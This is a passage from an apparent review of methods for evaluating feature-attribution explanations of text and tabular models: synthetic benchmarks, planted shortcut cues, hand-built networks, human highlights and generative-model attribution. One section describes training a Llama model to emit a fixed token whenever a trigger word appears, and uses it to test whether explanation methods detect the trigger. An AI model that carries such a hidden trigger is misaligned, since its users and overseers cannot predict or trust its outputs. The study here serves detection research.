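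SHAP scores very low here because the benchmark treats the model's coefficients as the correct answer. A coefficient measures how strongly the output responds to a column, while SHAP measures how much an applicant's value in that column contributed to the output. In the lender's score of 2 × income + age, income always has the larger coefficient. But for an applicant with an income of 0.1 and an age of 2.0 in standardised units, income contributes 0.2 and age contributes 2.0, so SHAP ranks age first and is marked wrong. Integrated Gradients, as usually defined, also measures contributions, so its perfect score suggests that the version tested left out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

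Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, generate the rows themselves. Their library, XAI-Bench, draws them from a distribution with a known formula, such as a multivariate normal. Shapley values require the model's expected output when only some columns are known, and a real table may contain few rows or none that match the known values. With a normal distribution, the expected values of the unknown columns (group 1) given the known ones (group 2) are

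$$\mu^* = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the two groups and the $\Sigma$ terms hold the variances and covariances. For two standardised columns with a correlation of 0.9, this says that the expected income of someone with an age of 1 is 0.9. A similar formula gives the spread. The tester can then train any model on the rows, including a neural network, and calculate the Shapley values that an explanation should match.

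For a neural network trained on columns with a correlation of 0.5, SHAP's scores correlated with the calculated values at 0.81 and LIME's at 0.71. SHAPR, the version of SHAP that Aas and colleagues designed for dependent columns, reached 0.93.

### Which correct answer?

SHAPR did better partly because it suited the target calculated above, which uses the known columns to infer something about the unknown ones. Liu and colleagues can also calculate Shapley values as if the columns were independent, which gives a different correct answer whenever they aren't. For the lender's original applicant, with an income of 1.5 and an age of −0.5, the independent version gives contributions of 3.0 and −0.5. If income and age have a correlation of 0.9, the calculation above gives about 4.1 and −1.6, because each column gets some credit for helping to predict the other.

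Liu and colleagues call the independent version "true to the model" and recommend it for explaining why a model led to a loan denial. They call the other version "true to the data" and recommend it for scientific questions, such as which genetic features affect the response to a drug.

Even after a tester chooses a definition of the correct answer, other tests may contradict it. On simulated data based on a table of wine quality, SHAPR came closest of all the methods to the calculated Shapley values, at 0.95. But on the remove-and-retrain test it scored 0.55, below the 0.70 for random scores.

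Knowing how the labels arose is also different from knowing how the model works, as in Song and colleagues' coin-toss example. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a benchmark built from the labels would mark a faithful explanation wrong if an accurate model relied on other columns correlated with those that the labels depend on. They make this criticism of XAI-Bench, but it applies less to the calculated Shapley values, which come from the trained model's own outputs.

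Their own synthetic data avoids the problem by making all 20 columns independent within well-separated clusters of rows. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must rely on the intended columns. Real columns are rarely independent, though, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the more realistic the data is, the harder it is to know the correct answer.

### Why natural text allows neither

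A linear model of text also has readable coefficients if its features are word counts. But it scores "not bad" as "not" plus "bad", so it lacks the dependence on context that makes transformers hard to explain. An explanation method could recover all the linear model's coefficients and still do badly on a transformer.

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of English sentences, so a tester cannot calculate a model's expected output given half the words of a review. A language model can suggest likely words for the gaps, but the "correct" scores would then depend on which language model the tester used. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) warn that XAI-Bench's synthetic data may not capture real text. *EvalxNLP*, their toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, relies on deletion tests and human annotations instead.

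### Planting a cue in the training data

Bastings and colleagues make part of the answer known by planting a shortcut, a simple cue that reveals the label, in some of the training texts. They confirm that the model has learned the shortcut, then check whether explanations identify it.

They used three kinds of cue. In the table, A, B and C stand for new tokens that never occur in the original data.

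| Cue | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | A means negative, B means positive |
| Token in context | The same, but only if C is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | A before B means negative, B before A means positive |

The last two imitate a shortcut that earlier research found in BERT models trained on long film reviews. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the models largely ignore the rest of the review. You can't tell what the reviewer thought of the film from "3" alone, and the same four words scattered through the review would not be a rating.

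To make a shortcut example, Bastings and colleagues pick a real text at random, insert the cue tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also insert a single cue token into some of the original texts without changing the labels. A model that treated every A as a sign of a negative review would get many of these texts wrong.

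They then train one model on the mixture and another of the same design on the original data. The first must be about as accurate as the second on ordinary texts, and its average loss of accuracy was at most 0.6 points. Both models then classify new texts that all contain a cue. The model trained on the mixture was right at least 99.7% of the time, which shows that it learned the rule. The other was right 50% of the time, which shows that nothing else in these texts helps to predict their labels.

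In about half of the shortcut examples, however, the planted label agrees with the review. A model might classify a glowing review as positive with or without the positive cue, so a faithful explanation could highlight the praise. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

The check is weaker for the two-token cues because every test text contains the complete cue. A model that ignored C and looked only for A or B would also score 100%. Training on the original texts with single cue tokens discourages this, but measuring accuracy on such texts would test for it directly.

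### Which methods found the cue?

The score is precision. For a two-token cue, this is the share of the explanation's two highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. For a single-token cue, only the top token counts. The table shows results for long film reviews.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
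| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The L2 norm of the gradient did best on BERT, with a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across all three datasets (short film reviews, long ones and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity). On the LSTMs, its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 for every two-token cue. A precision of 0.5 can mean that the method reliably finds one of the two tokens and misses the other. LIME and Integrated Gradients found more of the cue tokens in the same LSTMs, so the low precision was probably caused by the gradient norm and not the models.

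Averaging the gradient over the embedding's dimensions made the result much worse for BERT, where precision never exceeded 0.46. This is still far above chance, since a random ranking of a 200-token review would put the right token first once in 200 times. But a developer who relied on the mean would usually miss a token that decides the label by itself. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found planted tokens in short reviews only 12% to 13% of the time.

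Testing with only one kind of planted cue can make an explanation method look more reliable than it is. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time in all three datasets, but with a context token its precision on long reviews fell to 0.35.

The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the baseline. On short reviews with BERT, a padding baseline gave a precision of 0.79 for single tokens and 0.14 for ordered pairs. A mask baseline gave 0.71 for both.

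Each of these numbers comes from one training run. The large gaps, such as 0.99 against 0.41, recur across datasets and are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences may disappear with retraining.

### Cues made of ordinary words

The planted tokens are new to the model and appear mainly as part of the cue, so a method that flagged unfamiliar tokens would pass the test without showing what the model used. The test is harder when the cue is made of ordinary words.

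In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave beer reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could predict a label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A bidirectional LSTM trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles.

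Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight. Their average share of the weight over 11 training runs was 10.3%. Someone looking at the highlights would have had little reason to suspect that the articles mattered. The weights may still reflect what the model used, since the LSTM's vector at one position also carries information about nearby words, and the model could read the article from its neighbour's vector. But a reader who sees the neighbour highlighted would draw the wrong conclusion.

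Zhou and colleagues also made versions in which the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were chosen at random. These versions test whether a method can distinguish useful words from useless ones that look the same. When the useful articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average and the useless ones 5.9%, but the useful articles' share had a standard deviation of 25.7 points across runs. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% and the useless ones about 12.6%.

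### Networks built by hand

With a planted cue, the tester knows which tokens matter but not how the model processes them. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) removes this uncertainty by setting every weight in the network by hand.

In one task, the input is a string of the letters a, b, c and d. The network must answer yes if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, where the two letters of a pair must appear in that order but not necessarily side by side. Hao built two LSTMs that classify every string correctly. One counts letters and pairs, and the other updates a state after each letter.

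A deletion test is unusually reliable here because removing a letter always leaves a valid string. The table shows the average percentage of letters the tester had to remove, in the order the explanation ranked them, before none of the four pairs remained. Lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one letter with zeros | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
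| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated Gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network and did about as badly as random scores on the other. The two networks give the same output for every real string, but Integrated Gradients also depends on how they behave on inputs between the zero baseline and real letters, where they can differ. Someone with a trained network doesn't know which design it resembles, so they can't know which result to expect.

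Even complete knowledge of a network doesn't always settle which scores are correct. In the string aacb, either a can form the pair ab with the b. Hao expected both a's to receive credit, but on the counting network, replacing one letter at a time with zeros gives both a's a score of zero, because the other a still forms the pair. Single-word deletion does the same with "superb" and "wonderful".

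The hand-set weights may also create problems that are less common in trained networks. In a third task, matching brackets, all the gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero because the weights had pushed the network to extremes where its output is flat.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared hand-built and trained networks on the same artificial tables in *XAI-Units*, a set of small tests for attribution methods. When one column could cancel the effect of another, the average squared error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. When the columns interacted without cancelling, the error was 0.000 on the hand-built networks and 0.084 on the trained ones. However, the trained networks had learned the rules imperfectly, so the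 scores treated as correct may not be quite right for them.

*Tracr* (2023) converts readable programs into transformers, which gives hand-built networks the same architecture as current language models. However, a programmed transformer may still work quite differently from one that has learned from text.

### Models trained on artificial languages

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) let the network learn its own weights but choose a task with a known rule. They train it to distinguish correct strings of an artificial language from strings with a small error, and continue until it makes no mistakes. They argue that it must then have learned the rule, because no simpler cue would give perfect accuracy.

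They used this to test methods that score interactions between pairs of symbols. In one language, brackets of two types must match, so a good explanation should give each bracket its strongest interaction with its partner. An explanation scores 1 if it always does this and about 0.5 if its interactions are random.

The baseline again had a large effect. One method removes two symbols together and measures the change in the output. It scored 0.68 when it replaced the symbols with zeros and 1.00 when it replaced each with a bracket of the other type facing the same way. But English words have no known equivalent of "the other bracket type".

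Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They expected a word to interact most strongly with the word that parsing software identified as the one it depends on grammatically. The table compares two baselines for both the method that removes pairs and a version of Shapley values that scores interactions.

| Method and baseline | Brackets | English |
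|---|---|---|
| Removing pairs, zeros | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Removing pairs, random draws from training text | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interactions, zeros | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Shapley interactions, random draws from training text | 0.92 | 0.70 |

For both methods, the better baseline for brackets was the worse one for English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, meaning that nobody knows how to extend a guarantee from a controlled task to natural language. They also suggest that RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical dependencies than they expected, in which case the low scores on English would be due to the test rather than the methods. The random draws for English also came from simple word counts in a separate collection of books, so the random baseline was not quite the same in the two tasks.

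### A trigger word in a language model

Lee and colleagues used a planted cue to test a model that generates text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and to respond normally otherwise. A second version responded to the trigger more reliably but got worse at other tasks. The table shows the approximate share of total attribution that fell on the trigger word.

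| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values from samples | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, but their scores for the first are close to zero. The methods may have failed, or the first version may have relied on other parts of the prompt besides the trigger. The less reliably a model responds to the trigger, the less certain we can be that the trigger is the whole correct answer.

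The perfect score is also partly due to the design. If only the trigger controls the response, removing any other token changes nothing, so the method gives all the credit to the trigger. If the prompt contained two copies of the trigger, the same method could give both a score of zero.

The trigger's share of the total attribution is a stricter measure than the precision that Bastings and colleagues used. KernelSHAP gave the trigger only 13.5% of the total, but in a 50-token prompt that could easily be the highest score, which might be enough for someone looking for the cause of a strange response.

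Other recent work on language models gets its correct answers from grammar or does without them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares explanations of natural sentences with answers from parsing software and finds that the quality of the explanations differs between model families. This approach has the same weakness as Poerner and colleagues' agreement test, since the model may use another cue. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) introduces an attribution method and, like *DMDIntel*, relies on deletion tests.

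### Does success on a planted cue carry over?

A planted cue is much simpler than most of what a model learns from text, because it always predicts the label and no other word carries the same information. An explanation method could find every planted token and still divide credit badly among several words of praise whose meanings overlap or depend on context.

The results so far support this objection. Success didn't always carry over from one planted cue to another, or from an LSTM to BERT, so there is little reason to assume it carries over to natural cues. This is hard to test directly because the tester would need to know the correct scores for natural text.

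Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their explanation method finds it before they apply the method to the real model. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because if a method misses a cue that decides the label alone, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one. This argument also avoids much of the dispute about how to define importance. Coefficients and contributions can rank the columns of a table differently, but almost any definition of importance should rank a single decisive token first.

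A simple test can also expose faulty software. Lee and colleagues built a tabular classifier in which some columns added the same amount to the score of every class and so could not affect the prediction. Most explanation methods correctly gave these columns no credit, but the version of DeepLIFT in the widely used Captum library had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong case. After they corrected it, the error was zero.

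A failure counts against a method only for models of a similar design, though. Gradient times input did badly on BERT but found every single-token cue on the LSTM. Failures on hand-built networks are even weaker evidence, because gradient methods sometimes did better once a network had learned its own weights. A developer who suspects that a BERT classifier relies on ratings like "3 out of 10" would learn most by planting a cue of several tokens in the same kind of model. Judging by Bastings and colleagues' results, this test would rule out the mean gradient and leave the L2 norm as a reasonable choice, though the L2 norm might still miss the real ratings.

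## Can human judgement replace a known correct answer?

Testers know what a correct explanation should show when they have planted a cue, but not when the text is an ordinary review or news story. In those cases, many researchers ask people to highlight the words that justify the correct label, then check how closely an explanation matches the highlights. This test leaves the text intact and takes little computation, but it measures an explanation's plausibility to people rather than its faithfulness to the model.

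### How people mark a text

All seven datasets in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark come with human highlights. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to clinical trial reports that average 4,761 tokens. The instructions given to annotators also vary, and they partly determine which words get highlighted. In the sentence pairs, for example, if the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, annotators could mark words only in the second. An explanation that points to the first sentence of such a pair therefore counts as wrong, even if the model relied on that sentence.

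Many highlights are also incomplete. Someone justifying the label "positive" for a long film review can stop after highlighting two enthusiastic sentences, and an explanation that points to a third then gets a lower score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the test texts, and had doctors do this for the clinical trials.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three people, not always those who had chosen the label, highlighted the words that could justify it. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post had 23.

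Different people highlight different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 on these highlights, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tester has to merge the highlights into one "correct" answer, which depends on the merging rule. If only one of three people marked a word, a majority vote drops it, while a union keeps it.

The labels can be wrong too. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model's predictions differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and found 335 of the labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about people's identity. Reviewing only posts where the two differed may have made the researchers more likely to favour the model's predictions. But if even half of those 335 labels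 are wrong, the highlights that justify the wrong ones can't be used as correct answers.

### Scoring the overlap

The most common score is token F1. Precision, $P$, is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, and recall, $R$, is the share of people's words that the explanation found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a review ends "the ending is superb and moving". A person marks "the ending is superb", and an explanation selects "ending is superb and moving". They share three words, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67.

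Intersection over union divides the number of words in both the person's passage and the explanation's passage by the number in either, which gives 3/6 = 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues count a passage as a match only if this figure is above 0.5, so the explanation gets no credit here, even though the two passages differ only in where they start and stop.

The area under the precision-recall curve needs no cut-off, because it uses the explanation's whole ranking. The tester moves down the ranking one token at a time and records precision and recall at each step. If a person marked two tokens and the explanation ranks them first and third, precision is 1 at the first marked token and 2/3 at the second. The area is roughly the average of the two, 0.83. A random ranking scores about the share of tokens that people marked, which is 0.23 for the posts in Mathew and colleagues' dataset.

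These scores can contradict one another. Muscato and colleagues trained the same kind of model on majority-vote highlights and on union highlights. The union version did much better on intersection over union (0.495 against 0.141) and much worse on the area under the curve (0.239 against 0.745), where it was close to random.

A perfect F1 score of 1 is also not a realistic target. In DeYoung and colleagues' data, individual annotators averaged an F1 of 0.80 against the majority vote on film reviews and 0.62 on a set of yes/no questions. These figures overstate agreement, since each annotator's own marks counted towards the majority.

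### When the model and the reader use different words

A classifier may learn to label a review negative whenever it contains a planted token. A faithful explanation ranks that token first. If a person marks "dull" and "lifeless" in the same review, the faithful explanation gets an F1 of zero, while an explanation that picks those two words gets a perfect score, even though neither word affected the model's output. Scoring against human judgement therefore penalises an explanation for revealing a shortcut, which is often what a developer most needs to know. This is the main reason Jacovi and Goldberg treat agreement with people as a measure of plausibility only.

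Mathew and colleagues' results show that the two qualities don't always improve together. When they trained the attention weights of a recurrent network to match human highlights, token F1 rose from 0.369 to 0.506, but comprehensiveness hardly changed, from 0.278 to 0.281, and sufficiency got slightly worse. With BERT and LIME, the same kind of training raised comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.500, while token F1 fell a little, from 0.468 to 0.452. Deletion scores have many faults, but overlap with human highlights is clearly not a substitute for them.

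Defenders of human highlights can reply that not everyone needs faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the right balance depends on the application. A moderator with hundreds of posts to review may just want to find the offensive phrase quickly and judge it herself. Highlights that match what another moderator would mark help her do this, whether or not the model used those words. But they would not help her find out whether the model flags posts simply for mentioning a minority.

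Human highlights could also serve as a correct answer if the model were known to reason as people do. But that is hard to establish without already having a faithful explanation. High accuracy isn't enough evidence, as Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier showed. A tester could rewrite the marked words and see whether the prediction changes, but that is a deletion test or close to one.

### An explainer that learns from highlights

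In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which tokens people would mark. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, but not the word itself. Twelve of the weights measure how strongly the token that BERT uses for classification draws on this token, and the other twelve measure the reverse. ExpNet has only 417 learned parameters, and training it doesn't change BERT.

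The experiments used three tasks: hate speech, the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), and the grammar of English sentences (CoLA). ExpNet trained on two tasks and explained the third. People had highlighted the hate speech data, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the training highlights for the other two tasks. The table gives token F1.

| Test data | Random marking | Best of 12 other methods | ExpNet |
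|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.258 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| CoLA | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| HateXplain | 0.293 | 0.396 | 0.473 |

ExpNet comes first on every task, which is impressive on tasks it had not trained on, but the comparison is uneven. The 12 other methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens. For CoLA that number was 15, enough to cover nearly every sentence in full. Their recall was close to 1 and their precision about 0.21, almost exactly what marking every word would give. The CoLA scores therefore give almost no evidence of how well those methods rank words. The random score of 0.387 is also suspicious, because random marking should reach at most about 0.355 on these sentences.

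ExpNet could vary how many tokens it marked. On film reviews, it marked about 2.3 times as many as people did, while the best competing methods marked about 0.8 times as many. It found 66% of the words people had marked, compared with 32% for those methods, but its precision was lower (0.285 against 0.391). On a measure that uses the whole ranking without a cut-off, ExpNet led only on film reviews, and some gradient methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

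Even if ExpNet won a fair comparison, that would show only that BERT's attention weights contain enough information to predict which words people would mark. Mihaila did not test faithfulness, and argues that agreement with people is a more principled standard for high-stakes uses, given the problems with deletion tests. That seems like the wrong standard for a judge or an auditor, who needs to know what the model did. ExpNet was also trained only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, and its training rewarded it for ignoring any word that people had not marked. A good next step would be to run ExpNet on a BERT model with a planted cue. If it highlighted the praise and missed the cue, its high agreement with people would be a reason for concern.

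### Readers who already know the answer

A tester can show people an explanation and ask how they interpret it, instead of collecting highlights in advance. This is particularly problematic for text because readers can do the task themselves. Anyone who reads a review can tell whether it is favourable and which words show it, so they can attribute their own reasons to the model.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, had people predict the answers of two question-answering models. One was good at the task, and the other always chose the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Without explanations, people predicted the bad model's answer only 16% of the time, and 48% of the time they gave the correct answer to the question. Explanations helped with both models. Integrated Gradients did better than plain gradients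 on the good model (84% vs. 79%) but worse on the bad one (58% vs. 69%), so it would have looked like the better method if the study had used only the good model.

Readers can misread an explanation even when it shows its scores directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews, with every word shaded in red. For each sentence, the researchers picked one word and asked how important it had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so if people had judged only by the colour, no property of a word could have affected their ratings.

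The colour had by far the strongest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. They were higher in short sentences and later in the session. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings than their colour justified, which suggests that people were partly reporting what mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important.

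Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again in English with real Integrated Gradients scores. In all three studies, word length affected how important people thought a word was. The effect of sentiment did not reappear with the real scores, so it is less certain. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the length effect again on Wikipedia sentences with SHAP, and reports that the words next to a highlighted word also influence its perceived importance.

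Some of these distortions are easy to fix. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars of equal width above the words, the effect of word length disappeared, but people still judged each word relative to the others in its sentence. Adjusting the colours to cancel the expected errors removed the drift over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. A tester who uses ratings to compare two explanation methods should therefore at least use the same display for both, and include random scores to see how much the words alone affect the ratings.

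### Highlighting words or sentences

If scattered words are easy to misread, whole sentences might be easier to use. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested this with SHAP explanations of a BERT classifier on two tasks: identifying the sentiment of long film reviews and deciding whether a Wikipedia article has a promotional tone. Crowdworkers saw 50 texts with no highlights, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlight covered 10% of the text. The crowdworkers then had to give the correct label, not the model's prediction, though the model was over 90% accurate on both tasks.

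| Highlights | Film reviews, accuracy | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, average time for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

Highlighted sentences worked better than highlighted words on both tasks, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, although the paper describes sentences as significantly more effective. The p-values were .03 for film reviews and .10 for Wikipedia, and the threshold after correction for multiple comparisons was .017. The evidence is even weaker because the tests treat every answer as independent, when each group had only 12 to 15 people who gave 50 answers each. The clearest result is that people were worse at judging film reviews with highlighted words than with no highlights.

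A deletion test gave the opposite result. The tester deleted parts of the text in order of importance until the prediction changed. For film reviews, this took 15% of the text when the units were words and 61% when they were sentences. For Wikipedia, the figures were 38% and 57%. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because deleting a sentence to remove one important word also deletes all its other words. The important words were also spread over many sentences, so the tester might have to delete nearly all the sentences. Neither result settles which format is more faithful. The deletion test favours small units, and the people could label the text correctly using any informative passage, even one the model had ignored.

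### Experts and familiar tables

Someone who knows a table well also brings beliefs to it. A loan officer expects low income to count against an applicant, and may accept an explanation because it agrees, without looking further. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that data scientists have no clear idea what Shapley values show and rely on whatever fits a story or confirms what they already thought. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools for explaining models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could describe the charts accurately.

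People do better when they can see the whole model. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 participants looked at a decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease from fever and cough. They divided the credit for one patient's raised risk between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split, which is also what Shapley values give. The tree was small enough for participants to judge the model rather than the disease, which would not be possible with a forest of several hundred trees or a transformer.

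One advantage of tables is that a tester can hide what the columns mean. If the screen shows "column 4" instead of "income", the model and its explanation stay the same, but the loan officer can't rely on what she knows about income. González and colleagues mention studies that used invented settings for the same purpose, such as recommending medicines to aliens. With text, a tester could show readers a nonsense word in place of each real one while the model still receives the original. But although a reader can learn what seven unnamed columns do from a few dozen examples, they would have little chance of learning the same for thousands of nonsense words.

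## What is being explained when a model writes text?

A classifier gives a review one label, and a lender's model gives an applicant one score, so an explanation has to account for only one output. A language model that translates or answers questions writes many tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Before testing an explanation of such a text, an evaluator has to decide which output it explains and which inputs can receive credit.

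### Three questions about one translation

If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens already written. Suppose the prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black" and the model writes "Le chien est noir". If the four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the whole translation is about 0.62.

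Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, separates three questions about this translation:

| Question | Output explained | What can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir" as the next word? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words account for "noir", given the words already written? | "noir" | The prompt |
| Which prompt words account for the whole translation? | All four words | The prompt |

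In Nguyen's illustration, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit for the next word, "noir", to "Le chien est". When only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are reasonable, but someone who expected one and got the other would misread the scores.

Nguyen therefore asks researchers to state an "attribution contract" of five choices: the model score they are explaining, what they hold fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive credit. If they hold "Le chien est" fixed, the model still reads these words, but the attribution method doesn't vary them or give them credit.

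The generation process matters because some models don't write from left to right. Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked positions, so it has no fixed next token. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a tester could ask which step determined that answer, a question that doesn't apply to a classifier.

Misreading the scores can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact. A developer computes scores for the token where the mistake appears, and most of the credit goes to the words the model had just written, because they made that token predictable. A confusing sentence in the document may still have caused the mistake. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the document played no part. To check the document's influence, the developer has to hold the partial summary fixed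 and assign credit only to the document.

### How much credit goes to the model's own words?

To measure this, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 general-knowledge questions, with a baseline of zeros and at most 16 tokens per answer. On average, the total attribution, ignoring signs, divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| Tokens the model had already written | 29% |
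| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |
| Formatting markers of the chat | 36% |

The model's own words received a slightly larger share than the question did. Much of the formatting share went to the contentless marker that begins the text. These shares are for short answers, and the share for the model's own words could well be larger in longer answers, where the model has more of them to draw on.

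Excluding those words did more than remove their 29%. It also reordered the prompt tokens, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.63. Even the scale of the output mattered. The rankings for a token's probability and for the logarithm of that probability had a correlation of only 0.47, although the two numbers always rise and fall together. Plain gradients would give the same ranking for both, because

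$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}$$

and dividing every score by the same $p$ leaves the order unchanged. Integrated Gradients averages over many points between the baseline and the input, and $p$ differs from point to point, so the logarithm gives some points more weight.

Nguyen also found that completeness, which checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, can disagree with deletion, another standard check. The experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The median completeness error was 121% of the change in output with 50 steps along the path, and still 47% with 200 steps. The errors arose mainly because the model switched subnetworks along the path, which makes the output jump in ways the gradient doesn't capture. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced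 the errors to 37% and 17%.

Yet the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the tokens in a deletion test, and for 78% in an insertion test, which restores the top-ranked tokens first. The size of a ranking's completeness error was only weakly related to how well it did on either test. Requiring completeness would therefore rule out many rankings that contain useful information. Nguyen also says the test shows that the rankings are correct. That claim is too strong, because beating random scores is a weak standard and deletion has its own problems on an ordinary model.

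### Why the test has to keep the original answer

A tester can use rescoring to check whether "black" mattered to the translation. This means deleting "black" from the prompt, running the model on the shortened prompt followed by the original "Le chien est noir", and reading off the new probability of each word. If the probability of "noir" falls from 0.8 to 0.05 and those of the other words stay the same, the probability of the whole translation falls from about 0.62 to 0.04.

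If the tester lets the model write a new answer instead, it might write "Le chien existe". That answer doesn't contain "noir", so the tester can't measure a drop in the word's probability and has to compare two different texts. The result then depends on how the tester measures similarity. The new answer may also differ by chance if the model samples its words at random, and one different word early on changes the input for every later word. Nguyen's rule is to change only the features that can receive credit and measure the effect on the score being explained. A new answer shows what the model would have written without "black", which may be worth knowing, but the scores aren't meant to predict that.

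*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses rescoring to define the scores themselves. A prompt token's score is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(r \mid \text{prompt})}{p(r \mid \text{prompt without the information in token } \mu)}$$

where $r$ is the original response in both cases. The method leaves no gap where the token was but averages over every token that could stand there.

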